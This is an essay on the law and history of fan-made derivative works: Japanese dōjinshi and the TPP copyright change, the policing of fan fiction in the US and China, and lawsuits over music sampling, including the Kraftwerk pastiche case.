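
### Dōjinshi in Japan

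Dōjinshi are self-published works, many of them comics in which fans put famous characters into new stories. Fans sell them in specialist shops and at events. The biggest, Comic Market (Comiket), began in Tokyo in 1975 and draws hundreds of thousands of people. Japan has no general fair use defence and no exception for parody. Koji Okumura, a law professor at Keio University, says in *On the Enforcement of the Amendments Accompanying the TPP11 Agreement* (2019) that, put in extreme terms, these comics are nothing more than unauthorized adaptations, which survive because the original authors choose to overlook them.

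For a long time, criminal law left that choice to them. Copyright infringement was a complaint offence, meaning prosecutors could not bring charges unless the injured party asked, and police rarely investigated without a request.

On 5 January 1999, Nintendo and two other rights holders filed a complaint against an artist in Fukuoka who was selling an erotic comic by post. She had drawn it about Pikachu and Ash, the heroes of the *Pokémon* cartoon. Kyoto police arrested her eight days later, the first arrest of a dōjinshi artist, and held her for 22 days. She was fined for selling five copies at 600 yen each and keeping about a hundred more to sell. Her printer was also fined. Nintendo said that it could not tolerate sexual drawings that might damage the characters' image, and that children could easily buy a comic sold by post. It had sent no warning because dōjinshi artists use pen names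 and it could not be sure that a warning would arrive.

The dispute over a fan-made ending to *Doraemon* was about sales and confusion with the official work, not indecency. Doraemon is a robot cat from a children's manga whose creator died without writing an ending. A fan's ending circulated online from 1998, and in 2005 an artist calling himself Yasue T. Tajima turned it into a 20-page comic. Miller (2007), in *Author of False Doraemon Ending Issues Apology*, reports that he had sold more than 13,300 copies at about 500 yen by the summer of 2006. The publisher, Shogakukan, complained that this was far beyond normal dōjinshi sales and that some readers were asking whether the ending was real. Tajima apologized and shared his profits with Shogakukan and the creator's company. ComiPress' *The Truth Behind Shogakukan's Agressiveness Toward Doraemon Doujinshi?* (2007) reports that Shogakukan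 softened after primary school teachers said they wanted to use the comic in moral education classes.

Objections on grounds of taste returned in 2015 with *Nozoemon*, a risqué commercial parody of *Doraemon* in which the robot from the future is a girl. Its publisher recalled the only volume, citing "unsatisfactory elements in the content", and then cancelled the series. The publisher was a wholly owned subsidiary of the company that handles the Doraemon copyright business (Anime News Network, 2015). Taste therefore remained a ground for objection alongside copyright, because copyright owners can object to it too, and unlike Wertham, they don't have to prove that anyone was harmed.

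### Prosecution without a complaint

The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among twelve countries, required members to let prosecutors act against commercial-scale copyright piracy without a complaint from the copyright owner. Fans feared that the police, or a stranger with a grudge, could then start a case over a comic that the owner was happy to ignore.

During the government's consultation, Comiket's organizers warned that a crackdown would also harm the original rights holders. Film producers said they mostly cared about bootlegs, according to another Anime News Network (2015) report. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association also asked for care in its *Opinion on Prosecution Without Complaint under the TPP Agreement* (2015), which quoted a promise the government had made that November to limit the change so as not to chill derivative works. Okumura says some members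 of the official committee thought such a limit unnecessary because police were unlikely to ignore an owner's wishes, but most considered the chilling effect serious.

Japan's parliament passed the change on 9 December 2016, to take effect when the pact did. Weeks later President Trump withdrew the United States, so the pact could no longer enter into force. The other eleven countries agreed on a replacement. Japan tied its law to that instead, and the change took effect on 30 December 2018.

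The text is narrow. Under Article 123 of the Copyright Act, in the 2026 English translation by the Copyright Research and Information Center, or CRIC (2026), prosecutors can act without a complaint only if three conditions hold:

- The offender copied, sold or transmitted an "unaltered original" of a work that its owner sells.
- The offender wanted to make money from it or to damage the owner's profits.
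- The copying would unreasonably damage the profit the owner could expect.

A scanned volume of a current manga, sold online, meets all three conditions. A fan comic with new drawings and a new plot doesn't meet the first, and the official committee thought it usually wouldn't meet the third either, because it doesn't compete with the original. A dōjinshi that reprinted whole pages of the manga would be at more risk.

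Okumura stresses that this gives fans little protection. Their comics still infringe, the owner can still sue, and an owner's complaint can still lead to prosecution, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a fine of ten million yen. Most dōjinshi are safe because owners seldom use their right to refuse. It is hard to say how often they do, because an artist who withdraws a comic after a private warning leaves no public record.

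Some copyright owners now publish their terms for fan works. In November 2018 the makers of the anime *SSSS.Gridman* warned that they might stop sales of fan works that went beyond fan activity, and the retailer Melon Books removed every *Gridman* dōjinshi from its stock. The manga artist Ken Akamatsu, who had campaigned against the original proposal, explained that the owners would tolerate sales over a few days at Comiket but not permanent sales in shops (Morrissy 2019, *TPP Copyright Laws Come Into Effect in Japan*). Akamatsu had also backed the "dōjin mark", a symbol that an author can print on a manga to allow fan comics in advance, but only for sale at limited-time events.

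## Fan fiction

Fan fiction is prose that fans write about somebody else's characters, usually for pleasure and for free. It is the closest American counterpart to dōjinshi, and its legal position is similar. An American copyright owner controls sequels and adaptations, so a fan without permission can rely only on fair use.

The first science fiction fanzine, or fan-made magazine, was *The Comet* in 1930, according to Coppa's *A Brief History of Media Fandom* (2006). Star Trek stories were circulating in fanzines by the late 1960s, and the show's creator, Gene Roddenberry, gave them his approval.

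### Lucasfilm and the Star Wars zines

George Lucas was less relaxed about fan fiction. After *Star Wars* opened in 1977, his company, Lucasfilm, asked editors for four copies of each zine and let fans know by word of mouth that he would not accept explicit stories, above all gay ones. "Officially, we don't notice them," its fan liaison, Craig Miller, told an interviewer in 1980. Fanlore's *Open Letters to Star Wars Zine Publishers (1981)*, a page on a fan history wiki, reproduces the interview and the letters that followed.

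On 30 July 1981 a Lucasfilm lawyer, Howard Roffman, wrote to the editors of *Guardian*, which had printed a romance between Han Solo and Princess Leia. He admitted that the company overlooked most zines because the "costs of stopping such activities are often out of proportion" to the sums involved, but warned that their editors could no longer feel safe. In August Maureen Garrett, who ran the official fan club, told zine editors that their stories should be PG because the films were. She wrote that Lucasfilm might have to stop all zines if a few people persisted. She worried that a parent might catch a child reading a story that wasn't PG and complain to the church, the school or the *National Enquirer*.

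The editor of *Warped Space*, Lori Chapek-Carleton, had already sent her next issue to press. She left out six pages of one story and mailed them only to readers who signed a statement that they were over 18. She later reported that "everyone over-reacted, and the matter has pretty much died away", and that Lucasfilm now trusted editors' judgement.

In *The Poachers and the Stormtroopers*, the media scholar Henry Jenkins writes that the letters drove explicit stories underground, where they still circulated. He adds that by the late 1990s Lucasfilm had a strict policy against any fan fiction that might compete with its own novels. One large *Star Wars* fan site disputed this, saying that Lucasfilm had never closed general fan fiction sites and had discouraged only stories about same-sex couples.

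Lucasfilm no longer enforces its 1981 rule, and thousands of explicit *Star Wars* stories are online. The company never announced the change, so any date for the end of enforcement is a guess.

### An argument among X-Files fans

The first restrictions on online fan fiction may have come from fans themselves. Derecho (2008) argues in *Illegitimate Media*, a Northwestern University doctoral dissertation, that digital sampling and online fan fiction were both censored soon after they appeared. A New York court restricted sampling in 1991, while fan writers were silenced by their peers. Derecho traces both kinds of censorship to the American culture wars of the 1980s and 1990s.

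Derecho's evidence on fan fiction comes from a discussion group for stories about the television series *The X-Files*. The group opened in May 1994 on Usenet, a network of online forums. Readers soon complained that sex scenes made the two heroes act out of character, and by November the moderators had written rules asking authors to label adult stories. Of 86 explicit stories that Derecho found from March to December 1995, 60 opened with emphatic warnings. During a second quarrel that summer, one writer admitted that she had held a story back for weeks because of the "backlash". Explicit stories fell from 8 per cent of the total in April to 5 per cent in June and July, then returned to 8 per cent in September.

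The pressure was real, but the drop in explicit stories was small and could easily be chance. If explicit stories made up seven or eight per cent of the total, the group received about 115 stories a month, so the fall from 8 to 5 per cent amounts to three or four stories. Derecho could not find the hostile posts because the surviving archive is incomplete. By October 2000, 79 of the month's 393 stories were explicit, or 20 per cent. "Censored" is therefore too strong a word. The moderators created a labelling rule, and it spread. Derecho notes that almost all online fan fiction now carries a standard header with a rating and warnings. The original rule counts as replaced because other sites took over labelling as writers left Usenet.

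Her contrast between outside and inside pressure also fits only the first few years. In 1997 Usenet's administrators refused to hold a vote on a new group for *Star Wars* fan fiction, saying it would promote illegal activity. Jenkins points out that they had failed to block groups that traded child pornography. Many fans blamed Lucasfilm's legal letters for the refusal. After that, most of the pressure on online fan writers came from copyright owners and the companies that ran the websites.

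### Harry Potter and Anne Rice

In December 2000 Warner Bros., which was making the first Harry Potter film, demanded that hundreds of fan sites hand over their web addresses. Its letters were mostly about trademarks and threatened entire sites, whether or not they carried fan fiction. Claire Field, a 15-year-old in Britain, had until 15 December to comply before the matter went to solicitors, according to Fanlore's *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. The Register's *Warner Brothers bullies girl over Harry Potter site* reported that the studio had offered her £9.99 for the web address.

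Fans organized two linked campaigns, PotterWar in Britain and Defense Against the Dark Arts in the United States. Heather Lawver, the 16-year-old from Virginia who led the American campaign, was still running a boycott of Potter merchandise in July 2001, when The Washington Times (2001) profiled her. Warner had already given way on the main point by February. Its executive Diane Nelson told *USA Today* that the letters were no longer going out in bulk and that many recipients were "innocent, young fans", according to *USA Today has an article* (2001), a post by bkdelongTLC on a Potter news site. Warner later dropped its demand on Field too, so the campaign of letters ended within a few months.

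J. K. Rowling's agents set a narrower rule. From 2002 they sent cease-and-desist letters to sites with adult stories and left most others alone. Their lawyer, Neil Blair, told The Washington Post (2003) that Rowling was "flattered by genuine fan fiction" but that the agency feared seven-year-olds would stumble on pornography while looking for Harry Potter. Like Lucasfilm's rule, this one is now dormant, and explicit Potter stories are easy to find.

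The novelist Anne Rice objected to all fan fiction, sexually explicit or not. According to the fan blog Spacial Anomaly (2014), she demanded in the late 1990s that writers stop. In 2000 she wrote on her website that she did not allow stories about her vampires and that the thought of them upset her terribly. FanFiction.net, then the largest general archive, removed them. In 2012 she told an interviewer that she had found fan fiction easy to avoid and that her attitude was now live and let live. Her ban therefore counts as ending after about twelve years. However, FanFiction.net kept her on its list of forbidden authors for years afterwards. Rice lost nothing by changing her mind, but a website gains little by revising an old list, and readers who wanted stories about her vampires had already gone elsewhere.

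### FanFiction.net and LiveJournal

In September 2002, FanFiction.net also made a broader rule of its own, banning stories rated NC-17, the American film industry's adults-only label. It deleted the ones it had. The rule is still in force after 24 years, but enforcement has been patchy, with long quiet spells and a large round of deletions in 2012. Within months of the ban, other people had opened an archive specifically for adult stories, so the rule mainly moved such stories elsewhere.

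At the end of May 2007, LiveJournal, a blogging site used by many fan communities, suspended about 500 journals after a group named Warriors for Innocence complained that they encouraged child abuse. Staff had relied heavily on the interests that users listed in their profiles. They closed a Harry Potter fan fiction community, support groups for abuse survivors, and a Spanish-language group that discussed Nabokov's *Lolita*. The chief executive, Barak Berkowitz, apologized within days, and the company restored most of the journals. The mass suspensions ended almost at once, but the company kept the power to repeat them, and in August it permanently suspended two artists over sexual drawings of Potter characters.

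No court had ordered either site to remove stories. Both had advertisers to please, and they could remove a story without legal risk because users had agreed to their terms. Fans could argue fair use against a copyright owner, but they had no argument against the site's owner.

### An archive that fans own

Less than two weeks before the LiveJournal suspensions, the novelist Naomi Novik had proposed on that site that fans build their own archive. She was reacting to FanLib, a company that hoped to make money by hosting fans' stories. The suspensions won her plan many supporters. That autumn, fans founded the non-profit Organization for Transformative Works, which launched an academic journal, *Transformative Works and Cultures*, in 2008 and opened Archive of Our Own to the public in November 2009. The archive now holds well over ten million works.

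The Archive of Our Own is funded by donations, and the organization that runs it owns the servers, so no advertiser or investor can demand a purge. It welcomes explicit stories. Writers choose a rating and either flag a short list of subjects, such as rape and major character death, or state that they have chosen not to warn. The system is a more elaborate version of the headers used on X-Files fan fiction.

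The organization's volunteer lawyers also made it easier for writers to contest legal threats. Since 1998, American law has required websites that want protection from copyright suits to take a story down when the copyright owner sends a valid complaint. The writer can then send a formal reply, after which the site may restore the story unless the owner sues within about two weeks. A 16-year-old who receives a cease-and-desist letter will usually give up, but a lawyer willing to argue fair use for free can make the owner either sue or drop the matter.

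Copyright owners have had good reasons to stay silent about fan fiction. Roffman admitted in 1981 that enforcement cost more than it was worth, and Warner learned that suing customers brings bad publicity. Companies also found fan writers useful. According to Derecho, a Sony team built a website around the teenage drama *Dawson's Creek* in 1998 after reading fan fiction about it, and recruited 25 creators of fan sites as unpaid advisers. At its peak, the site drew 25 million page views a week.

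No US court appears to have decided whether non-commercial fan fiction is fair use. Derecho knew of no online fan writer who had gone to court by 2008, and the later cases all involve sales or fundraising. Fans' best arguments are that they take no money and that few readers skip the original because they have read a free story about it. But fan stories often borrow a whole cast and setting, and the copyright owner has the right to license sequels. The Supreme Court weakened the fans' position somewhat in 2023, when it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation and held that adding new meaning to a work does not by itself make a use fair. That case concerned a paid magazine licence, though, so the legal status of free stories is about as uncertain as before.

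### Selling the stories

Most fans believe they must not sell their fan fiction. Derecho knew of only one writer who had put hers up for sale online, and other fans condemned her so fiercely that she and the shop withdrew it at once. Derecho thinks they gave up too easily. Hip-hop producers sold records full of unlicensed samples for years and built an industry before the courts stepped in. She suspects that fan writers, most of them women, had learned not to expect payment.

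She also thought that *Suntrust v. Houghton Mifflin* (2001) had removed the legal objection. Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone* retells *Gone with the Wind* through Scarlett O'Hara's enslaved half-sister. The trustees of Margaret Mitchell's estate sued, and a judge blocked publication. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, lifted the ban. It reasoned that a parody did not have to be funny if it borrowed from a work to criticize it, and that Randall's novel attacked Mitchell's picture of slavery. One judge remarked that the estate asked authors of authorized sequels to avoid interracial sex and homosexuality, which made it unlikely ever to license a book like Randall's. The two sides settled in 2002.

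Derecho reads too much into the case. The judges found only that the publisher would probably win at trial, and most fan stories are affectionate rather than critical. In 2009 J. D. Salinger won an injunction against an unauthorized novel about an elderly Holden Caulfield, the hero of *The Catcher in the Rye*. An appeals court sent the case back because the judge had applied too lenient a test for injunctions, but agreed that Salinger was likely to win.

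Rights holders may tolerate free fan work but sue when someone tries to sell it, as happened with the Harry Potter Lexicon. Rowling had publicly praised the Lexicon, an online encyclopedia rather than a story, and it had been up for years before anyone objected. When a small publisher announced a printed edition in 2007, she and Warner sued. A New York judge blocked the book the next year because it copied too much of her wording, and awarded $6,750 in damages. In 2023 a California court went further and ordered Demetrious Polychron to destroy his copies of a *Lord of the Rings* sequel he had written and sold, after he had sued Amazon and the Tolkien estate for copying it.

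Amazon opened Kindle Worlds in June 2013 to sell fan fiction legally. It started with licences for *Gossip Girl*, *Pretty Little Liars* and *The Vampire Diaries*, and added others later. Amazon paid authors 35 per cent of net revenue for works of at least 10,000 words and 20 per cent for shorter ones. In exchange, it took exclusive rights for the whole term of copyright, and the owner of the series could reuse the fan's new characters without paying the fan. Amazon did not allow pornography or stories that mixed two series. It closed Kindle Worlds in August 2018.

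The terms probably kept many writers away, and Amazon never had a licence for the biggest fandoms. Changing the characters' names was also a better way for writers to earn money. E. L. James had posted an early version of *Fifty Shades of Grey* as fan fiction about the *Twilight* vampires. The published version, with new names and no vampires, sold more than 100 million copies, and neither Amazon nor Hollywood owned a share of the characters.

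Fan films cost more to make than stories, so producers had to raise money. The makers of *Axanar*, a *Star Trek* film with professional actors, raised over a million dollars from fans. Paramount and CBS sued in December 2015, and Judge Gary Klausner rejected the fair use defence in January 2017. The producers planned to show the film free, but Klausner considered it commercial because they had used *Star Trek*'s popularity to raise money and stood to benefit indirectly. The ruling is the closest thing to a decision on free fan works. The parties settled weeks later, before a jury could hear the case, and the producers agreed to cut the film to two 15-minute parts.

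In June 2016, while the case was pending, the two companies published guidelines for fan films. A story can run to 15 minutes, or 30 in two parts, with no further episodes. Producers can raise up to $50,000, must show the film free, and cannot pay their cast or crew. The content must be suitable for families. A fan who follows the rules can expect not to be sued, but gets no licence. The guidelines are still in force after ten years, though some series already in production exceeded the limits without being sued. Like the limits that some Japanese owners set on dōjinshi, they cap the money involved.

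### China

In China, official pressure on fan fiction and related writing has increased. In February 2020, fans of the actor Xiao Zhan reported a story on Archive of Our Own that cast him as a transgender sex worker. On 29 February, the site became unreachable from mainland China. Other internet users blamed Xiao's fans and boycotted the brands he advertised, but the government has not lifted the block in nearly seven years.

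The prosecutions have mostly concerned danmei, fiction about romance between men, written and read by women. Much of it is original, but it shares writers, readers and websites with fan fiction. Prosecutors use Article 363 of the criminal law, which covers obscene material for profit and is far older than the recent arrests. In 2018 a court sentenced a writer with the pen name Tianyi to ten years for a book that had sold 7,000 copies (Metro Weekly, 2025).

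Global Voices' *Hundreds of women writers arrested as China extends crackdown on ‘Boys’ Love’* (2025) lists three sentencing bands: up to three years, three to ten years, and ten years to life. Judicial guidelines from 2004 set the band partly by earnings, with thresholds of 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 yuan (about $34,500). This helps explain the case of Li Xin, co-author of a series published in Taiwan. According to wchereads, a newsletter that translates Chinese reporting, the royalties were over 300,000 yuan and the first sentence, in November 2023, was ten years. An appeal court cut it to four. Under the same guidelines, 10,000 clicks can also be enough for a conviction, though a readership that was large in 2004 is small now. Legal experts quoted in Caixin Global's *Police in Northwest China Detain Writers of Gay Erotic Fiction* (2025) called the guidelines outdated.

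Many writers had moved to Haitang, an adult site in Taiwan that mainland readers reach by getting around the censors. In 2024 police from Jixi, a county in Anhui province, arrested more than 50 of its authors across the country. One of them, Ci Xi, could not repay their earnings and received five and a half years in prison, according to PEN America's *Ci Xi*. Another top writer received four and a half years, according to Varsity, a student magazine in Hong Kong. In 2025 police in Gansu province began a second round of arrests. They summoned one writer from Chongqing, about 1,000 kilometres away, over 4,000 yuan in readers' tips, according to The Independent's *Mounting public anger in China*.

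Critics call this "remote fishing" because police look in other provinces for people to charge. Legal scholars told Radio Free Asia (2025), in *Chinese police crackdown on writers of online erotic fiction*, that the officers were exceeding their jurisdiction. *The Ugly Beauty of Boys' Love in the Ruins* (2026), an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, argues that local governments use the writers' money to cover budget shortfalls. That is hard to prove from outside, but it would explain why an old law was enforced more often.

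Courts are now applying the same article to pictures made with AI. On 26 October 2026, a court in Jinhua, in eastern China, gave seven people suspended sentences of eight months to two years for selling more than 130,000 obscene images of characters from Chinese animation. They had earned about 160,000 yuan in total, according to *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026), a report in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). One of them, a former restaurant waiter surnamed Chen, let fans vote on which character to alter next and sold the sets for 5 to 20 yuan. A customer who had paid 10 yuan for a set reported him to the police.

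## Music sampling

Hip-hop producers sold records that sampled older ones, and the owners of the older records sued them. Fan writers have seldom had to defend their work in court, mostly because they gave it away.

A sample is a piece of an existing recording, such as a drum pattern, a bass line or a single shout, that a producer copies into a new one. The producer may slow it down, change its pitch, loop it or layer it with other samples. In the 1970s, DJs did something similar by hand with two copies of the same record. By the late 1980s, ordinary studios could afford digital samplers, and producers could build a whole track out of other people's recordings.

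A sample normally needs two permissions because a record contains two works. The composition is the melody and words, and usually belongs to a music publisher. The sound recording captures a particular performance, and usually belongs to a record company. A producer who hires a guitarist to replay a riff instead of sampling it needs permission only for the composition. Either owner can refuse or charge any price, since the 1909 licence for piano rolls and cover versions never extended to samples.

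The Verve, a British rock band, sampled an orchestral version of a Rolling Stones song in its 1997 single "Bitter Sweet Symphony". The band had a licence for the recording but not for the composition, and the company that controlled the composition refused permission until it received all the songwriting income. Mick Jagger and Keith Richards gave their share back to the Verve's singer, Richard Ashcroft, in 2019.

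### The American rulings, 1991 to 2020

The first disputes ended in settlements. In 1989 members of the Turtles, a 1960s pop group, sued the rap group De La Soul for looping a fragment of a Turtles record. "Sampling is just a longer term for theft," said Mark Volman of the Turtles. Many older musicians agreed, while producers saw sampling as a way of playing an instrument.

A judge took Volman's side in *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records*, decided on 17 December 1991. The rapper Biz Markie had built "Alone Again" on a piano figure and three words from Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 hit "Alone Again (Naturally)". His lawyer had written to O'Sullivan's side for permission, but the album came out before they granted it. Judge Kevin Duffy, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, treated the letter as proof that the defendants knew they needed a licence. He opened his opinion with "Thou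 shalt not steal", stopped sales of the track and referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who never brought charges.

As a precedent the ruling was weak. Duffy did not discuss fair use, or whether a sample could be too small to matter. The defendants had mostly disputed who owned the copyright and pointed out that other rappers did the same. A trial judge's opinion also binds no other court. Record companies nevertheless took it as a warning and began to insist on permission for every sample they could identify. Biz Markie called his next album *All Samples Cleared!*

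Three years later the Supreme Court gave rappers a defence that few samples fit. 2 Live Crew had asked the publisher Acuff-Rose for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", offering to pay, and released their version after it refused. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) Justice David Souter, writing for a unanimous court, held that a commercial parody can be fair use. The more a new work changes the meaning of the old one, the less its commercial purpose counts against it. Souter added that the relevant harm is sales lost to a substitute, not demand lost to ridicule. The court sent the case back for evidence on whether the song hurt the market for non-parody rap versions, and the parties settled, with 2 Live Crew taking a licence.

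Only the composition was at issue in *Campbell*, and 2 Live Crew was making fun of Orbison's song. Most producers sample a record because they like how it sounds, and they have no comment to make on it. (The same group also had an album declared obscene by a federal judge in Florida in 1990. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1992.)

In *Newton v. Diamond* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that the Beastie Boys had not infringed the copyright in a composition they sampled, because the copying was *de minimis*, or too trivial for the law to notice. The group had looped six seconds of "Choir", by the jazz flautist James Newton, through their song "Pass the Mic". They had paid his record company $1,000 to license the recording but had no licence for the composition. Newton's playing was distinctive because he sang into the flute while he blew, but the majority reasoned that this sound belonged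 to the recording. The sample used only three notes of the composition over a held one, and the majority concluded that an average listener would not have recognized them as Newton's.

Two years later the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, refused to apply that idea to recordings. *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005) came out of a lawsuit in which companies that controlled much of the music of George Clinton's band Funkadelic brought nearly 500 claims against about 800 defendants. The rap group N.W.A. had taken two seconds of a Funkadelic guitar chord, lowered the pitch and looped it in a track that appeared in a film. The trial judge thought no ordinary listener would recognize the source. The appeals court reversed him and wrote, "Get a license or do not sample."

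American copyright law allows anyone to imitate a recording if the imitation consists "entirely" of newly recorded sounds. The judges inferred that a record containing any copied sounds must infringe, however little it takes. They also argued that a flat rule is easy to apply, that nobody samples by accident, and that license prices would stay reasonable because a producer could always record the riff again. The argument about prices is fair for a guitar chord but much weaker for a James Brown scream, which is worth sampling because it is his. The court left open whether a sample could be fair use.

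Other judges disagreed. In 2014 a New York trial judge threw out a claim over the syllable "oh" in a Jay-Z song, and in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016) the Ninth Circuit rejected *Bridgeport* outright. The producer Shep Pettibone had allegedly copied a 0.23-second burst of horns into Madonna's "Vogue" from an earlier record he had worked on. Judge Susan Graber wrote that Congress included the law's sentence about imitations to limit the owner's rights, and that limiting rights in one situation does not make them unlimited in all others. Her reading of the text is the better one. Listeners who would not notice the horns could not prefer "Vogue" to the older record because of them. One judge dissented, arguing that even a tiny sample physically takes something the owner paid to make.

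The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, so a quarter-second sample can be lawful in Los Angeles but infringing in Nashville. Because a record sold nationwide can draw a lawsuit in either place, a cautious company gets permission for the sample.

In *Estate of Smith v. Graham* (2020), the Second Circuit ruled on the rapper Drake's use of a 1982 spoken track by the jazz organist Jimmy Smith, who declared that jazz was the only real music that would last. Drake opened "Pound Cake" with about 35 seconds of the track, edited to say that "only real music" would last, whatever its genre. The court agreed with the trial judge that Drake had turned Smith's remark against itself, and that this was fair use. Drake's side had licensed the recording, and only the composition was in dispute, so the case does not show that an unlicensed copy of a recording is fair use, although it is sometimes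 cited as a ruling that sampling is fair use. The decision was also a summary order, which does not bind later judges. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Warhol Foundation probably makes the same argument harder to win.

### What clearance costs

Getting the two permissions is called clearing a sample. The producer or a specialist firm sends the new track to the record company and the publisher, who listen to it and quote a price. Both usually want an advance. The record company usually also wants a royalty on each copy, and the publisher usually wants a share of the new song's copyright.

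Heavy sampling is impractical because the owners of each sample can ask for a share of the new song. If four publishers each ask for 40 per cent, their claims total 160 per cent. Terms that work for a track with one prominent sample are therefore impossible for one with fifteen, even if each owner's request is reasonable on its own.

Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola estimated what sample clearance would have cost two densely sampled albums, Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990) and the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989), at later prices. Their book, *Creative License* (2011), draws on interviews with more than a hundred musicians, lawyers and others in the music business. They sorted the samples by how famous the source was and how much of it the new track used, then applied rates that professional sample clearers gave them. At those rates, Public Enemy would have lost $4.47 on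 every copy sold and the Beastie Boys $7.87. *Paul's Boutique* is certified for two million sales in the United States, which would make the loss nearly $16 million.

No group would have released an album on those terms; it would have dropped the expensive samples, negotiated lower prices or hired a band. The figures also depend on the sorting and on prices that interviewees remembered. They are therefore better treated as evidence that nobody could afford to make such albums under the later system than as an estimate of what the system cost musicians. The Beastie Boys' engineer, Mario Caldato, put the actual bill for rights on *Paul's Boutique* at about $250,000, or 12 cents a copy. If he is right, clearance already existed in 1989, and the lawsuits changed how many samples needed it and how much it cost.

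In *How Copyright Affected the Musical Style and Critical Reception of Sample-Based Hip-Hop* (2014), the musicologist Amanda Sewell compared records that well-known groups made before and after *Grand Upright*. She found that the groups used fewer samples afterwards and less often layered several to make one groove. The timing fits the legal explanation, but the study covers only a handful of groups and has no comparison group of producers whom the ruling did not affect. Taste was also changing, as Dr. Dre's *The Chronic* (1992) made it fashionable to have musicians replay old funk records. Replaying also saved the cost of licensing the recording, so the effects of fashion and law are hard to separate.

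Hip-hop kept growing despite sample clearance, and by the late 2010s it was among the most popular kinds of music in the United States. Clearance mainly hurt records that had already been made and the dense collage style, which layered many samples. De La Soul's early albums stayed off streaming services until March 2023, largely because the old sample agreements did not clearly cover digital distribution and the catalogue's new owner had to renegotiate many of them.

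Owners may also gain from being sampled. *Sampling Increases Music Sales* (2019), by Mike Schuster, David Mitchell and Kenneth Brown, found that older songs sold more after a later hit sampled them than before. This counts against the idea that a sample replaces the original. But the study covered only songs sampled in hits, and most hits are licensed and heavily advertised. An obscure track would bring its source far less attention. A rise in sales also would not settle a fair use case, because judges may still count the lost licence fee as harm.

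### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

One of the longest legal disputes over a sample began in Germany. In 1977 the electronic band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall", a track with a rhythm of metallic blows. Twenty years later the producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas copied about two seconds of it, slowed it down and looped it under "Nur mir", a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk's founders sued. Klassen-Rock (2026), in *Metall auf Metall*, dates the dispute from 1999 and the first judgment, in Kraftwerk's favour, from 2004.

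German judges first asked whether Pelham had needed the sample. According to the BGH (2020), Germany's highest civil court, Kraftwerk's members argued that he could have played the sequence himself. In 2008 the court had held that copying even the smallest snippet of a recording infringes. It allowed an exception for new works that keep their distance from the original, unless the producer could have recreated the sound. The Hamburg appeal court heard evidence and decided that Pelham could have recreated it.

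The Constitutional Court overturned these judgments in 2016. It reasoned that re-recording a sound is no substitute for sampling it in a genre that works by quoting records, and that producers cannot rely on licences because owners are free to refuse them. It considered Kraftwerk's financial loss slight by comparison. The case might have ended there if it had involved only German law.

But recordings also fall under an EU directive of 2001, so the BGH referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). On 29 July 2019 the CJEU ruled that a record company may forbid others to sample even a very short piece of its recording, unless the new track makes the sample unrecognizable to listeners. It also rejected Germany's general exception for free adaptations, because the directive's list of exceptions didn't include it. On 7 June 2021 Germany replaced that exception with one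 for caricature, parody and pastiche, which the directive allows.

"Pastiche" ordinarily means an imitation of somebody's style, but its legal meaning was unclear. In April 2022 the Hamburg appeal court decided that "Nur mir" was a pastiche, and Kraftwerk appealed. In *Metall auf Metall V* (2023), the BGH asked the CJEU whether the pastiche exception was a catch-all for artistic engagement with earlier works, and whether it required humour or an imitation of style.

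The CJEU answered on 14 April 2026. According to its press release, the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), pastiche is no catch-all. A new work qualifies if it does three things:

- It evokes an existing work.
- It is noticeably different from that work.
- It uses some of the work's characteristic protected elements to enter into a recognizable "artistic or creative dialogue" with it.

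A pastiche's dialogue with the original can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement, and a sample can be part of it. Hidden imitation and plagiarism do not qualify. A defendant doesn't have to prove what he intended, as long as someone who knows the original could recognize the pastiche.

Under the 2019 EU ruling, a producer who distorts a sample beyond recognition doesn't need an exception, because that copying falls outside the record company's rights. The later ruling allows recognizable samples as pastiche if the new track engages with the old one. The risk is greatest for recognizable samples that merely fill out the beat.

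On 3 September 2026 the BGH applied the test and dismissed Kraftwerk's appeal. In its summary, reprinted in Beckmann's *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (2026), the court added that a claim for unfair imitation will usually fail too if copyright law permits the copying. Otherwise, owners might have used competition law to recover what they had lost under copyright.

The ruling covers only part of the time that "Nur mir" has been on sale. Pelham's lawyers set out the three periods in Schalast's *3p, Moses Pelham und Sabrina Setlur gewinnen (erneut) vor dem Europäischen Gerichtshof* (2026):

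| Period | Result for the same two seconds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 2002, before the EU directive applied | Lawful | Final |
| December 2002 to June 2021 | Infringing | Before the Constitutional Court |
| Since 7 June 2021 | Lawful as pastiche | Decided by the BGH in September 2026 |

Schalast says that most of the song's commercial success fell in the first period. The second period is the subject of a complaint before the Constitutional Court, which sent eleven questions about it to the Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, in February 2024. Preiss (2026) reported in *Kraftwerk sample saga heads to next chapter after German copyright ruling* that a decision was expected before the end of the year. No ruling had been reported by early December.

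Reports therefore differ on whether Pelham owes Kraftwerk money. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk* that Ralf Hütter, the surviving founder, says courts have ordered Pelham to pay damages. Schmahl (2026) repeats this as settled in *Sampling Copyright EU 2026*. But any such order can only concern the middle period, and the Constitutional Court could still overturn it.

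#### How much the ruling changed

Pelham's lawyers think sampling now has a firm legal basis across the EU. Schalast says the new definition applies immediately in every member state and protects memes and remixes as well as hip-hop. This goes a little too far, because the CJEU says that member states "may" provide an exception for pastiche. EU law requires one only for uploads to sharing platforms such as YouTube. For other uses, the ruling helps musicians only in countries that have chosen to provide the exception.

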